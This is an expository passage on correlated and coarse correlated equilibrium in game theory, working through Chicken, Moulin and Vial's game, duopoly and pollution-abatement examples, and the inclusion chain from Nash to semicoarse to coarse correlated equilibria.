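The second distribution gives each driver 3/4 × 14/3 + 1/4 × 7 = 5.25 on average. A driver who hears "Swerve" is indifferent between obeying and going Straight, because 2r ≥ s holds with equality for the row driver and 2c ≥ s does for the column driver. If a mediator recommended that both swerve 60% of the time and recommended each pure equilibrium 20% of the time, each driver would average 5.4 if both obeyed. But a driver who heard "Swerve" would then expect the other to swerve with probability 3/4, and would get 5.25 on average from going Straight but only 5 from obeying.

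No correlated equilibrium gives the drivers more than 5.25 each on average. Since the four probabilities add up to one, their total payoff is 12s + 9(r + c) = 9 + 3s − 9d. Adding the two inequalities for "Swerve" gives r + c ≥ s, so s is at most 1/2 and the total is at most 10.5.

Correlation can also make both drivers worse off than independent mixing. Suppose the mediator recommends a crash with probability 1/5 and each pure equilibrium with probability 2/5. A driver who hears "Swerve" knows that the other will go Straight, and obeys for a payoff of 2. A driver who hears "Straight" expects the other to swerve with probability 2/3 and is indifferent. This is a correlated equilibrium, yet each driver gets only 3.6 on average, compared with 14/3 in the mixed Nash equilibrium. This is possible because the definition requires only that no driver can gain by disobeying alone.

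### Aumann's model of states and private information

In Aumann's 1974 paper, the players observe events outside the game and choose their actions accordingly, without a mediator. The model consists of a set of states of the world, a probability π(ω) for each state ω, and, for each player, a partition of the states into cells. When a state occurs, player i learns only which cell contains it. A strategy σᵢ assigns an action to each state, and it must assign the same action to all states in a cell because the player cannot tell them apart.

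In this setting, a correlated equilibrium is a list of strategies σ that are best responses to each other. It is a pure Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the players see their signals before they act. No player has to toss a coin, because the uncertainty comes from the states. For every player i, every cell P and every alternative action bᵢ,

Σ π(ω) [uᵢ(σ(ω)) − uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states ω in P.

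The states could be the results of horse races or elections, where people disagree about how likely each result is. According to Forges and Ray, Aumann's main aim was to study what happens when players base their strategies on such events. Correlated equilibrium, as usually understood, is the special case in which all players share one probability distribution over the states, called a common prior.

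One of Aumann's examples gives each player in Chicken a third action. The four corner cells contain the payoffs used above, with Top and Left as the swerving actions.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The new actions eliminate the two lopsided equilibria of Chicken. At the top right, the row player would switch to Middle to get 3 instead of 2, and at the bottom left, the column player would switch to Centre. Three Nash equilibria remain. In one, both players choose the middle action and get 4 each. In another, they never use the middle action and mix as in Chicken, and each gets 14/3. In the last, they use all three actions, with probabilities 8/23, 11/23 and 4/23, and each gets 56/23, or about 2.43. So no Nash equilibrium gives either player more than 14/3.

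A device now outputs A, B or C, each with probability 1/3. The row player learns only whether the output is A, and the column player learns only whether it is C. Suppose the row player chooses Bottom after A and Top otherwise, and the column player chooses Right after C and Left otherwise.

| Output | Row player learns | Column player learns | Actions | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | not C | Bottom, Left | 7, 2 |
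| B | not A | not C | Top, Left | 6, 6 |
| C | not A | C | Top, Right | 2, 7 |

Each player gets 5 on average. The row player cannot improve on this strategy after either signal. After A, the column player is certain to choose Left, so Bottom gives the row player 7, Top 6 and Middle 0. After "not A", outputs B and C are equally likely, so the column player chooses Left or Right with equal chance. Top then gives (6 + 2)/2 = 4, Bottom (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 and Middle (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The column player's calculation is the same with A and C exchanged.

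This is a stronger example than Chicken itself. In Chicken, a driver might reject the mediator's plan, with its payoff of 5, and hold out for the pure equilibrium that gives them 7. Here both players do better with the device than in any Nash equilibrium, so neither has reason to hold out for one.

### Replacing any device with a mediator

The device with outputs A, B and C has the same effect as a mediator who draws (Top, Left), (Top, Right) or (Bottom, Left) with equal probability and tells each player their own action. A mediator can replace any device in this way. The distributions over action profiles that players can reach with some device and some equilibrium σ are exactly those that satisfy the linear inequalities for a mediator. This result is called the canonical representation of correlated equilibrium.

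For the proof, take any device and any equilibrium σ of the game with that device. Let p(a) be the total probability of the states in which σ produces the action profile a. Suppose a mediator draws a from p and tells each player only their own action.

Consider a player i who hears aᵢ. Under the original device, player i chose aᵢ in one or more cells. In each of those cells aᵢ was at least as good as any alternative bᵢ, so the inequality for the cell holds. Add up these inequalities for all the cells in which player i chose aᵢ. The result is

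Σ π(ω) [uᵢ(aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(ω)) − uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ(ω))] ≥ 0,

summed over all the states with σᵢ(ω) = aᵢ. The bracket depends on the state only through the others' actions. Grouping together the states in which the others play the same a₋ᵢ, whose probabilities add up to p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ), therefore gives

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0.

This is the mediator's inequality, so obeying is optimal. The argument uses the fact that an action that is best in each of several situations is also best for someone who does not know which of them has arisen.

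For the converse, suppose p satisfies the mediator's inequalities. Let the states of the world be the action profiles, with probabilities p, and let each of player i's cells contain all the profiles with the same aᵢ. This makes the mediator a special case of a device, and obedience is an equilibrium of the game with that device.

A slightly richer version of Chicken illustrates the replacement. Both drivers see a coin toss. If it lands heads, a mediator advises them privately using the distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If it lands tails, a traffic light shows red to one road and green to the other, and each road is equally likely to get red. The row driver swerves after two different signals.

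| Row driver's signal | How often | Chance the other swerves | Payoff from swerving | Payoff from going Straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, then "Swerve" | 3/8 | 2/3 | 14/3 | 14/3 |
| Tails, then red | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only "Swerve" | 5/8 | 2/5 | 3.6 | 2.8 |

In the last row, a mediator replaces the whole arrangement, recommending that both drivers swerve with probability 1/4 and recommending each pure equilibrium with probability 3/8. A driver who hears only "Swerve" no longer knows how the coin landed, but swerving was optimal either way, so it still is. Each driver's average payoff remains 4.875.

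The result helps an analyst who does not know what signals the players can see, because checking the inequalities covers all possible signals. Aumann used the same calculation in 1987 to derive correlated equilibrium from assumptions about the players' rationality. The equivalence depends on letting the device vary, however. With one particular device, the players may reach only a few of the correlated equilibria. In the extreme case, where the device always gives the same signal, players who do not randomise can reach only the pure Nash equilibria of the original game.

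The canonical representation does not appear in Aumann's 1974 paper. Moulin and Vial called it known and easy to check in 1978, and Aumann says a conversation with the mathematician Lloyd Shapley made the equivalence clear to him. Forges and Ray place it within a broader result, Roger Myerson's revelation principle of 1982.

### Information that the mediator leaves out

Splitting signals may break obedience, although merging them preserves it. In an example from Brandl, the row player gets 1 for matching the column player's action and 0 otherwise, while the column player always gets 0. The mediator always recommends the first action to the row player and recommends each action to the column player half the time. The row player is indifferent between the two actions and obeys.

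Now suppose the row player has two identical copies of the first action. The mediator recommends copy one with probability 2/3 and copy two with probability 1/3. When the row player hears "copy one", the column player chooses the first action with probability 3/4, so obeying is still optimal. When the row player hears "copy two", the column player always chooses the second action, so the row player should disobey. The overall frequencies of the actions are unchanged, but the recommendations are no longer an equilibrium because the row player learns more from them about the column player's action.

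Replacing a device with a mediator may remove beliefs that the players would have held. Bach and Perea (2020), in *Two definitions of correlated equilibrium*, show that Aumann's original version and the mediator version agree before anyone has seen a signal, but can differ in both beliefs and behaviour once the players have received their information. In the coin and traffic light example, a row driver who swerves under the original device believes that the other will swerve with probability either 2/3 or 0. With the mediator, that probability is 2/5, a belief that no swerving driver held before. Optimal behaviour also changes, because going Straight is just as good as swerving after heads and "Swerve", but strictly worse for a driver who hears only "Swerve".

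Bach and Perea trace the difference to the "one theory per choice" condition, under which a player can't hold two different beliefs about the others that lead to the same action. The mediator version satisfies this condition because each action comes with a single recommendation and therefore a single belief. Aumann's version allows a driver to swerve on different occasions because of different beliefs about the other driver. Perea (2025), in *Correct and Symmetric Beliefs in Standard Games*, likewise obtains the mediator version by adding this condition to the assumptions that lead to Aumann's. The distinction matters for predicting what a player with particular information will believe or could reasonably do, but not for predicting how often each outcome will occur.

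Replacing a device can also change which other equilibria are available. Suppose a mediator in Chicken tells both drivers to swerve with probability 1/5 and recommends each pure equilibrium with probability 2/5. Obeying is an equilibrium and gives each driver an expected payoff of 4.8. But if both drivers do the opposite of what is recommended, they crash with probability 1/5, and otherwise exactly one of them swerves. This is the correlated equilibrium with an expected payoff of only 3.6, and neither driver can gain by obeying while the other still does the opposite. The canonical representation guarantees that obedience is an equilibrium, but not that the players will choose it.

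*What it is to Obey* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studies when this should worry the designer of the device. If players know all the payoffs, a designer who expects the equilibrium that is best for them loses nothing by using only recommendations. A designer who expects the worst equilibrium also loses nothing, because under any device players can ignore the signals and play a Nash equilibrium. But a designer who cares about both, for example by averaging the best and worst results, can sometimes do better with richer signals. Whitmeyer's proof builds on a game that Indrajit Ray constructed in 2002, in which both obedience and disobedience are equilibria under direct recommendations. A more elaborate device can produce the same desired outcome without the equilibrium in which everyone disobeys.

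## Coarse correlated equilibrium: players who decide before the recommendation

In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players decide whether to follow the mediator before they hear their recommendations. The mediator announces the joint distribution p, and each player either commits to playing whatever action the mediator draws for them or picks their own action without seeing their recommendation.

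The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium if

Σₐ p(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every player i and every action bᵢ in Aᵢ, where the sum runs over all action profiles. The first term in the bracket adds up to player i's expected payoff when everyone signs up. The second adds up to the payoff from playing bᵢ every time while the others stay signed up, and it depends on p only through p₋ᵢ, the marginal distribution over the others' actions. A player who is thinking of refusing therefore needs to know how often the others will play each combination of actions, but not how those actions relate to the player's own recommendation.

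Mixed deviations again add no constraints, so the definition requires one inequality for each action of each player, or m₁ + … + mₙ in total. A game with two players and three actions each has six inequalities, compared with twelve for correlated equilibrium.

Forges and Ray express the definition through a larger game in which each player can either commit to the device or choose an action. The distribution p is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when everyone committing to the device is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game.

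In Chicken, making the drivers decide before the recommendation doesn't change which schemes are equilibria. Suppose, as in the previous section, the mediator recommends that both drivers swerve 60% of the time and recommends each pure equilibrium 20% of the time. A driver who signs up averages 5.4. A driver who refuses and always goes Straight meets a swerving opponent 80% of the time and averages 5.6, so this scheme is not a coarse correlated equilibrium either. With only two actions, always going Straight differs from following the recommendations only when the mediator says "Swerve", so it is the same deviation as disobeying "Swerve". Forges and Ray note that the two concepts coincide whenever every player has two actions, so they can differ only if some player has at least three.

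### Moulin and Vial's game

Moulin and Vial supplied the standard example.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |
| **Middle** | 1, 4 | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |

Top gives the row player more than Bottom in every column (3 against 1, 1 against 0 and 4 against 2), and Left gives the column player more than Centre in every row (3 against 1, 4 against 2 and 1 against 0). Strictly dominated actions have probability zero in every correlated equilibrium, so Bottom and Centre are never played. In the two-by-two game that remains, Top is better than Middle against both Left and Right, and Left is better than Right against both Top and Middle. The only correlated equilibrium, and hence the only Nash equilibrium, is therefore Top and Left, which gives each player 3.

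Suppose a mediator draws one of the three diagonal cells, each with probability 1/3. A player who commits to following the recommendation before seeing it gets 3, 7 or 2, for an average of 4. A row player who refuses faces Left, Centre and Right with equal probability.

| Row player's choice | Left | Centre | Right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Always Top | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8/3 |
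| Always Middle | 1 | 7 | 0 | 8/3 |
| Always Bottom | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The column player also averages 4 by signing up and gets at most 8/3 on average by refusing, which happens when they play Left or Right. The scheme is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium, and each player's average payoff is a third higher than in the Nash equilibrium.

The scheme would no longer be an equilibrium if the players heard their recommendations before deciding whether to follow them. A row player told to play Bottom would know that the column player would play Right, and would switch to Top for 4 instead of 2. A column player told to play Centre would switch to Left for the same gain. A row player who has to decide in advance can't switch only when told to play Bottom. Always playing Top gains 2 when the mediator draws the bottom right cell, but loses 6 when the mediator draws the centre cell, where the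 row player would get 7 by following the scheme.

The players can do better still. Georgalos, Ray and SenGupta (2020), in *Nash vs. Coarse Correlation*, study a variant of this game and point out that the mediator can leave out the top left cell. In the original game, a coin toss between the centre and bottom right cells pays each player 4.5 on average. A player who commits to a fixed action instead gets at most 3.5, from Middle for the row player or Right for the column player. The two payoffs in a cell never add up to more than 9, so no scheme can give both players more than 4.5.

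The larger game also has an equilibrium in which both players refuse to sign up. If the column player refuses and plays Left, a row player who signs up for the three-cell scheme gets 3, 1 or 1, an average of 5/3, and would do better to refuse and play Top. Subjects in Georgalos and colleagues' experiment tended towards this equilibrium.

### Delegation and binding agreements

The argument for coarse correlated equilibrium is that people often hand over decisions before they know what they will be. Member states may let an agency set their emission limits, and the firms in a cartel may let its leader set their output. Dokka, Moulin and colleagues (2023), in *Equilibrium design in an n-player quadratic game*, treat the correlation device as such a commitment mechanism and compare it with the 1992 United Nations climate convention. They concede that the concept is harder to interpret than correlated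 equilibrium, which follows from assumptions about rational players.

This is a limited kind of binding agreement. Each player chooses whether to sign and is bound if they do, but they cannot make their signature conditional on someone else's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract that took effect only if both suspects signed could secure mutual loyalty, but a coarse correlated equilibrium cannot, because a suspect does better by deciding in advance to betray than by joining any scheme that sometimes requires their loyalty. *Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* (2022) proves the corresponding result for games with very many interchangeable players, where every coarse correlated equilibrium recommends only the strictly dominant strategy if there is one.

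*Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) introduces a version with a weaker commitment for games with several moves. At each move, a player decides whether to accept the next recommendation before seeing it. Accepting binds the player for that move only, but a player who declines receives no further recommendations.

### Duopoly, public goods and pollution

In some standard economic models, coarse correlation helps the players although ordinary correlation cannot. In *Improving Nash by coarse correlation* (2014), Hervé Moulin, Indrajit Ray and Sonali Sen Gupta studied a class of symmetric two-player games with quadratic payoffs, including duopolies in which firms choose how much to produce and games in which two people contribute to a public good. They computed the highest total payoff that any coarse correlated equilibrium can reach, and showed that a lottery over only two action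 profiles can reach it.

For example, suppose two firms produce q₁ and q₂, the market price is 1.5 − q₁ − q₂, and firm i's cost per unit is 0.5 − qᵢ/4, which falls as it produces more. Firm 1's profit is then q₁(1 − ¾q₁ − q₂). In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 0.4 and earns 0.12. If instead a coin toss decides which firm produces 2/3 while the other shuts down, the active firm earns 1/3 and each firm averages 1/6, or about 0.167. This is the profit of a perfect cartel, and customers pay a price of 0.83 instead of 0.70. A firm that refuses the arrangement before the toss expects its rival to produce 2/3 half the time and nothing otherwise. Its best fixed output is 4/9, which earns only about 0.148, so it accepts the arrangement.

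Similarly, suppose two people each get Q − Q²/2 from total contributions of Q, and each pays 0.5 per unit they contribute. In every Nash equilibrium, the contributions add up to 0.5. If a coin toss picks one person to contribute 0.75 alone, both gain on average.

*Coarse Correlated Equilibria in an Abatement Game* (Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta, 2014) gives a third example. Two countries choose how much pollution to remove. If they remove q₁ and q₂, country 1 gets (q₁ + q₂) − 2(q₁ + q₂)² − q₁², and country 2's payoff has the same form. Each removes 0.1 in the Nash equilibrium. In the best coarse correlated equilibrium, a fair coin toss determines which country removes about 0.122 and which about 0.089.

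| Game | Coin toss assigns | Average payoff from signing up | Best payoff from refusing alone | Average Nash payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duopoly | 2/3 and 0 | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.120 |
| Public good | 0.75 and 0 | 0.281 | 0.242 | 0.250 |
| Pollution | 0.122 and 0.089 | 0.1106 | 0.1106 | 0.1100 |

The gain is 39% in the duopoly, 12.5% in the public-good game and only about 0.5% in the pollution game. Moulin and colleagues argue that even half a percent matters at the scale of climate policy. In their example, the Nash equilibrium already achieves 99% of the best possible total, and the lottery closes about half of the remaining gap.

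Ordinary correlation adds nothing in these games because they are potential games. A potential game has a single function P of all the players' actions such that, whenever one player changes action, P changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. In the duopoly, P = q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂ − ¾(q₁² + q₂²), which is strictly concave and has its maximum at the Nash equilibrium. If a mediator sometimes recommends other outputs, each firm could respond by producing slightly closer to its Nash output than recommended. If both firms did this, P would rise from every point other than the maximum, and for small shifts this rise is the sum of what the firms would gain by shifting alone. At least one firm would therefore gain by shifting, which can't happen in a correlated equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the firms can't make this shift because it depends on hearing the recommendation.

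All three games have infinitely many actions, since a quantity can be any non-negative number. The definition of coarse correlated equilibrium still applies, with expected values in place of sums. The equilibria in the table remain equilibria if players must choose from a finite list that includes the assigned quantities, because this restriction only removes possible deviations. The argument about potential games relies on arbitrarily small shifts, so it does not work with a finite list.

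The gains depend on the costs. In the duopoly, if the cost per unit is constant at 0.5, firm 1's profit is q₁(1 − q₁ − q₂). Let m be a firm's average output under a device that treats both firms alike. A firm that signs up earns at most m − 2m², while one that refuses can earn (1 − m)²/4, which is larger by (3m − 1)²/4. Firms therefore sign up only if m = 1/3, the Nash output, and then they earn no more than the Nash profit of 1/9. This fits a result in *Coarse correlated equilibria in linear duopoly games*, where Ray and Sen Gupta (2013) proved that certain devices centred on the Nash outputs are coarse correlated equilibria, and that any small one-sided change to such a device destroys the equilibrium. In the pollution game, Moulin and colleagues found that the Nash equilibrium is the only coarse correlated equilibrium if the cost parameter is at least as large as the benefit parameter.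 In their example, the cost parameter is 1 and the benefit parameter is 2.

A mediator may also have aims that the players do not share. In the same pollution game, Dokka and colleagues found that the coarse correlated equilibrium that removes the most pollution removes 53% more than the Nash equilibrium, but leaves each country about 35% worse off. A coin toss picks one country to remove about 0.306 while the other removes nothing, and each country's average payoff is about 0.072 instead of 0.11. Both would prefer to have no scheme. But a country that refuses alone still faces a partner who has signed up, and its best fixed action also yields only 0.072. If one refusal cancelled the whole agreement, both countries would refuse. If the mediator must leave the countries at least as well off as in the Nash equilibrium, it can increase abatement by at most 11.5%.

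### Dominated actions

The main objection to coarse correlated equilibrium is that it can recommend strictly dominated actions. In Moulin and Vial's game, the three-cell scheme has the row player choose Bottom a third of the time, although Top gives a higher payoff against every column action. It also has the column player choose Centre a third of the time. In the coin-toss scheme with a payoff of 4.5, exactly one player takes a dominated action on every draw. Correlated equilibrium never recommends strictly dominated actions, and Brandl makes their exclusion one of the axioms that characterise it.

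Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, give a game in which a coarse correlated equilibrium uses only dominated actions. Each of two players gets 1 if both choose the same letter, A or B, and 0 otherwise. Each letter also has an inferior copy, A⁻ or B⁻, which counts as the same letter but lowers its user's payoff by ε. The table gives the row player's payoffs, and the column player's follow by symmetry.

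| | A | A⁻ | B | B⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **A⁻** | 1 − ε | 1 − ε | −ε | −ε |
| **B** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **B⁻** | −ε | −ε | 1 − ε | 1 − ε |

For any positive ε, A dominates A⁻ and B dominates B⁻. Suppose a mediator tosses a coin and assigns either A⁻ to both players or B⁻ to both. A player who signs up gets a payoff of 1 − ε, because the players always match. A player who refuses must choose one fixed action and matches only half the time, so their best payoff is 1/2. The scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/2.

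*Coarse correlated equilibrium is too lax* gives a numerical version of this game in which each player receives a sealed envelope containing an action. The player must either open it and play that action or leave it closed and play whatever they like. According to the note, the equilibrium makes sense only if each player expects the other to act irrationally. It is then worthwhile to match the other player's bad choices, which a player can do only by opening the envelope.

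A defender can reply that players who have committed to the scheme never choose between Bottom and Top. They choose earlier, between the whole scheme and a fixed action, and no fixed action dominates the scheme. In Moulin and Vial's game, Top yields 1 when the column player chooses Centre, while the scheme yields 7. The dominated actions also serve a purpose there, because each player sometimes accepts a payoff of 2 so that the other can get 7.

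This reply works less well for the matching game. It explains why a player who is offered the scheme would sign up, but not why anyone would offer it. A mediator who assigned A to both or B to both would give each player a payoff of 1, and the players would obey even after hearing their recommendations. The reply also requires enforcement, because if a player can read the recommendation and then act differently, the conditions for correlated equilibrium apply instead.

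### The names of the concept

In the study of repeated play, coarse correlated equilibrium arises without players making any commitment. Suppose two players have played a game for many rounds, and let p(a) be the share of rounds in which they played the profile a. A player's regret for an action b is the average payoff that b would have earned against the other player's past play, minus the average payoff the player received. Regret is the left-hand side of the coarse inequality with its sign reversed, so p is a coarse correlated equilibrium exactly when no player has positive regret for any action.

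This is why researchers on learning call the set of coarse correlated equilibria the Hannan set. Average play approaches this set under simple learning rules, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk warn that we can often infer very little from this about what the players will do. Average play can approach the set even when players use only dominated actions, although the authors show that a large class of these rules eliminates such actions.

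Moulin and Vial reached the concept differently, by asking when players who mix over all their actions in a Nash equilibrium could all do better with a correlation scheme. They found that this is impossible exactly in what they called strategically zero-sum games, even if the schemes include those that players must accept in advance. They did not name the concept, so some later authors, including Andrzej Nowak in 1988 and Ferenc Forgó in 2010, called it weak correlated equilibrium. The present name is Peyton Young's, from 2004. The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden used it in 2009, and Moulin had adopted it by 2014.

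## Why every Nash equilibrium is correlated and every correlated equilibrium is coarse

Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, because a recommendation drawn independently carries no information about the other players' actions. Every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, because a player who cannot gain by disobeying any particular recommendation also cannot gain by committing to one action before seeing the recommendation. In many games each set is strictly larger than the one before it, but in some classes of games two or all three coincide.

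### The two inclusions

Let σ be a Nash equilibrium, and let p(a) = σ₁(a₁) × … × σₙ(aₙ) be its product distribution. Suppose a mediator draws a profile from p and recommends aᵢ to player i. Since the players' actions are independent, p(a₋ᵢ | aᵢ) = p₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ), so player i still expects the others to play σ₋ᵢ. The mediator recommends only actions with positive probability under σᵢ, and by the indifference condition each of these is a best response to σ₋ᵢ. Obeying is therefore optimal after every recommendation, so p is a correlated equilibrium.

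Now let p be any correlated equilibrium, and fix a player i and an action bᵢ. For every recommendation aᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over a₋ᵢ. Adding up these inequalities over all of player i's actions aᵢ gives

Σₐ p(a) [uᵢ(a) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0,

which is the coarse inequality for bᵢ. Forges and Ray derive the inclusion this way. The converse fails because a sum can be non-negative even if some of its terms are negative, so a loss after one recommendation can outweigh a gain after another.

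### Independent play

A coarse correlated equilibrium that is a product distribution is a Nash equilibrium. If p is the product of the mixed strategies σ, player i gets uᵢ(σ) by committing to follow the recommendations drawn from p, and uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) by always playing bᵢ. The coarse inequality is then uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(bᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for every player i and action bᵢ. This makes σ a Nash equilibrium, since it is enough to check deviations to single actions.

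The Nash, correlated and coarse correlated conditions are equivalent for product distributions. Yan and Patris, in *Other Notions of Equilibria*, describe the coarse condition as the one for a mixed Nash equilibrium without the restriction to product distributions. A correlated equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium, and *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) gives the traffic light as an example.

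If players randomise independently, each using the same action probabilities as in a correlated equilibrium, the result need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the correlated equilibrium of Chicken that gives each driver an expected payoff of 5.25, each swerves with probability 3/4. If the drivers randomised independently with that probability, each would do better by always going Straight.

### Deviations as maps

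The rules φ introduced for correlated equilibrium, which map recommended actions to played ones, can describe all three concepts. If the others obey, player i's gain from φ is

Σₐ p(a) [uᵢ(φ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)].

In a correlated equilibrium, no player can raise their expected payoff by using a map from recommended actions to played actions. A coarse correlated equilibrium only rules out gains from constant maps, which choose the same action after every recommendation. Every correlated equilibrium is therefore coarse. A Nash equilibrium is a product distribution that meets either condition, because the two are equivalent for product distributions. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore correlated.

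Greenwald and Jafari, in *A General Class of No-Regret Learning Algorithms and Game-Theoretic Equilibria*, define a Φ-equilibrium, for any set Φ of maps, as a distribution under which no player gains by applying a map in Φ. A larger Φ imposes more conditions and so leaves fewer equilibria.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how much the conditions can differ. Suppose the winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a tie gives both 0. A mediator picks one of the three gestures with equal probability and recommends it to both players, so they tie if both follow it. The table gives one player's gain from each switch, multiplied by the 1/3 chance of the recommendation.

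| Recommended | Play Rock | Play Paper | Play Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Paper | −1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| **Column total** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The column totals are the gains from constant maps. None is positive, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "Rock" knows that the other player will choose Rock and can win with Paper. The player wins every round by using the map that sends each recommendation to the gesture that beats it.

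A similar table exists for any player and any joint distribution, with D(a, b) denoting the entry in row a and column b. A map φ selects one entry from each row, so its gain is Σₐ D(a, φ(a)), where a runs over the player's own actions. If no entry is positive, the sum cannot be positive, so ruling out profitable single swaps also rules out profitable maps.

The same holds for players who randomise their responses. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) represents a randomised response as a matrix φ, where φ(a, b) is the probability of playing b after hearing a. Correlated equilibrium allows deviations by any matrix whose rows each sum to one, while coarse correlated equilibrium allows only those with identical rows. The gain from deviating is the sum of φ(a, b)D(a, b) over all a and b. When the rows are identical, this is a weighted average of the column totals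 of D, so randomising cannot produce a gain if no constant map does.

Correlated equilibrium already rules out gains from every map, so no set of maps gives a stronger concept. Greenwald and Jafari conclude that learning rules based on this kind of regret need not lead to Nash equilibrium. Nash equilibrium also requires the players' actions to be independent, which conditions on deviations cannot guarantee.

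The table also shows why dividing a recommendation between two identical copies of an action can destroy a correlated equilibrium, as in an earlier example. The division splits one row into two, and a zero or negative entry can split into a positive part and a more negative part. The column totals stay the same, so a coarse correlated equilibrium survives any such division, as Brandl finds.

### Semicoarse correlated equilibrium

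Many sets of deviations lie between the constant maps and all maps. Ahunbay and Bichler (2025), in *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games*, chose one that fits players who learn by projected gradient ascent. In each round, such a player shifts their mixed strategy in the direction that raises their expected payoff fastest. If the result is not a valid probability distribution, they move to the nearest one. When the steps shrink at a suitable rate, average play approaches the set of semicoarse correlated equilibria, in which no player gains from either of two kinds of deviation:

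- The player picks a set S that contains some but not all of their actions. If the recommendation is in S, they draw an action uniformly from those outside S. Otherwise they obey.
- The player arranges some of their actions in a cycle. If the recommendation is in the cycle, they play one of its two neighbours with probability 1/2 each. Otherwise they obey.

If S contains every action except b, the first kind of deviation always leads to b. Every semicoarse equilibrium is therefore a coarse correlated equilibrium. Both kinds are randomised maps, so every correlated equilibrium is semicoarse. The chain becomes

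Nash ⊆ correlated ⊆ semicoarse ⊆ coarse correlated.

In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform distribution over the three ties is a semicoarse equilibrium but not a correlated one. Replacing Rock with a coin toss between Paper and Scissors gains nothing on average, because the opponent also plays Rock, so Paper wins and Scissors loses. Swapping Rock and Paper gains 1/3 after one recommendation and loses 1/3 after the other. The remaining semicoarse deviations also yield zero. A player could win every round by replacing each recommended gesture with the one that beats it, but this is not a semicoarse deviation because it moves only one way around the cycle of gestures, and a semicoarse deviation around a cycle must go both ways equally often.

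Ahunbay and Bichler separate semicoarse from coarse equilibrium using a game in which the row player always gets 0 and the column player gets the following payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the mediator recommends (Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) with probability 3/8 each, and (Top, Middle) and (Bottom, Middle) with probability 1/8 each. The column player gets 3/4 on average by committing to follow the mediator and at most 1/2 from a fixed action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the column player can obey "Left" and "Right" and toss a coin between those two actions when told "Middle". This gains 1/2 each time the mediator recommends Middle, or 1/8 on average. In a semicoarse equilibrium the mediator never recommends Middle, and gradient ascent also stops playing it.

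The refinement can remove implausible outcomes from economic models. Suppose two firms with no costs each post a price, customers buy 1 − q units from the firm with the lower price q, and the firms split the sales if they tie. If any price is possible, the only Nash equilibrium has both firms charging zero. Now suppose a device draws a price between 0 and 1/4 with density 1/√q and assigns it to both firms. Each earns about 0.035 on average, while a firm that refused the scheme and posted a fixed price could earn at most about 0.033, so the scheme is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Similar equilibria remain when prices must be multiples of a small unit, but Ahunbay and Bichler prove that every semicoarse equilibrium then randomizes only over pure Nash equilibria, in which both prices are at most one unit above zero.

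A drawback is that the semicoarse set depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Adding a copy of an action changes what "uniformly" means in the first kind of deviation, so it can change which distributions are equilibria. In a two-bidder auction, Ahunbay and Bichler found a semicoarse equilibrium far from the Nash equilibrium when the permitted bids were evenly spaced. When they spaced the low bids more closely, their numerical results suggested that bids must be close to the Nash equilibrium.

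### Players with two actions

Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria coincide when every player has two actions. For a player with actions a and b, the table of gains has two rows and two columns, with zeros on the diagonal, so each column's total equals its single off-diagonal entry. The coarse inequality against always playing b is therefore the same as the correlated inequality against switching from a to b. The set of Nash equilibria can still be smaller, as it is in Chicken.

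Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria can differ once one player has a third action, as the game with Left, Middle and Right shows. *A Lyapunov Optimization Approach to Repeated Stochastic Games* (2013) gives another game with three actions for one player and two for the other, in which both players can earn significantly more in a coarse correlated equilibrium than in any correlated equilibrium.

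All three sets coincide if each player has an action that strictly dominates all their others, as in the prisoner's dilemma. This holds for any number of actions.

### Two-player zero-sum games

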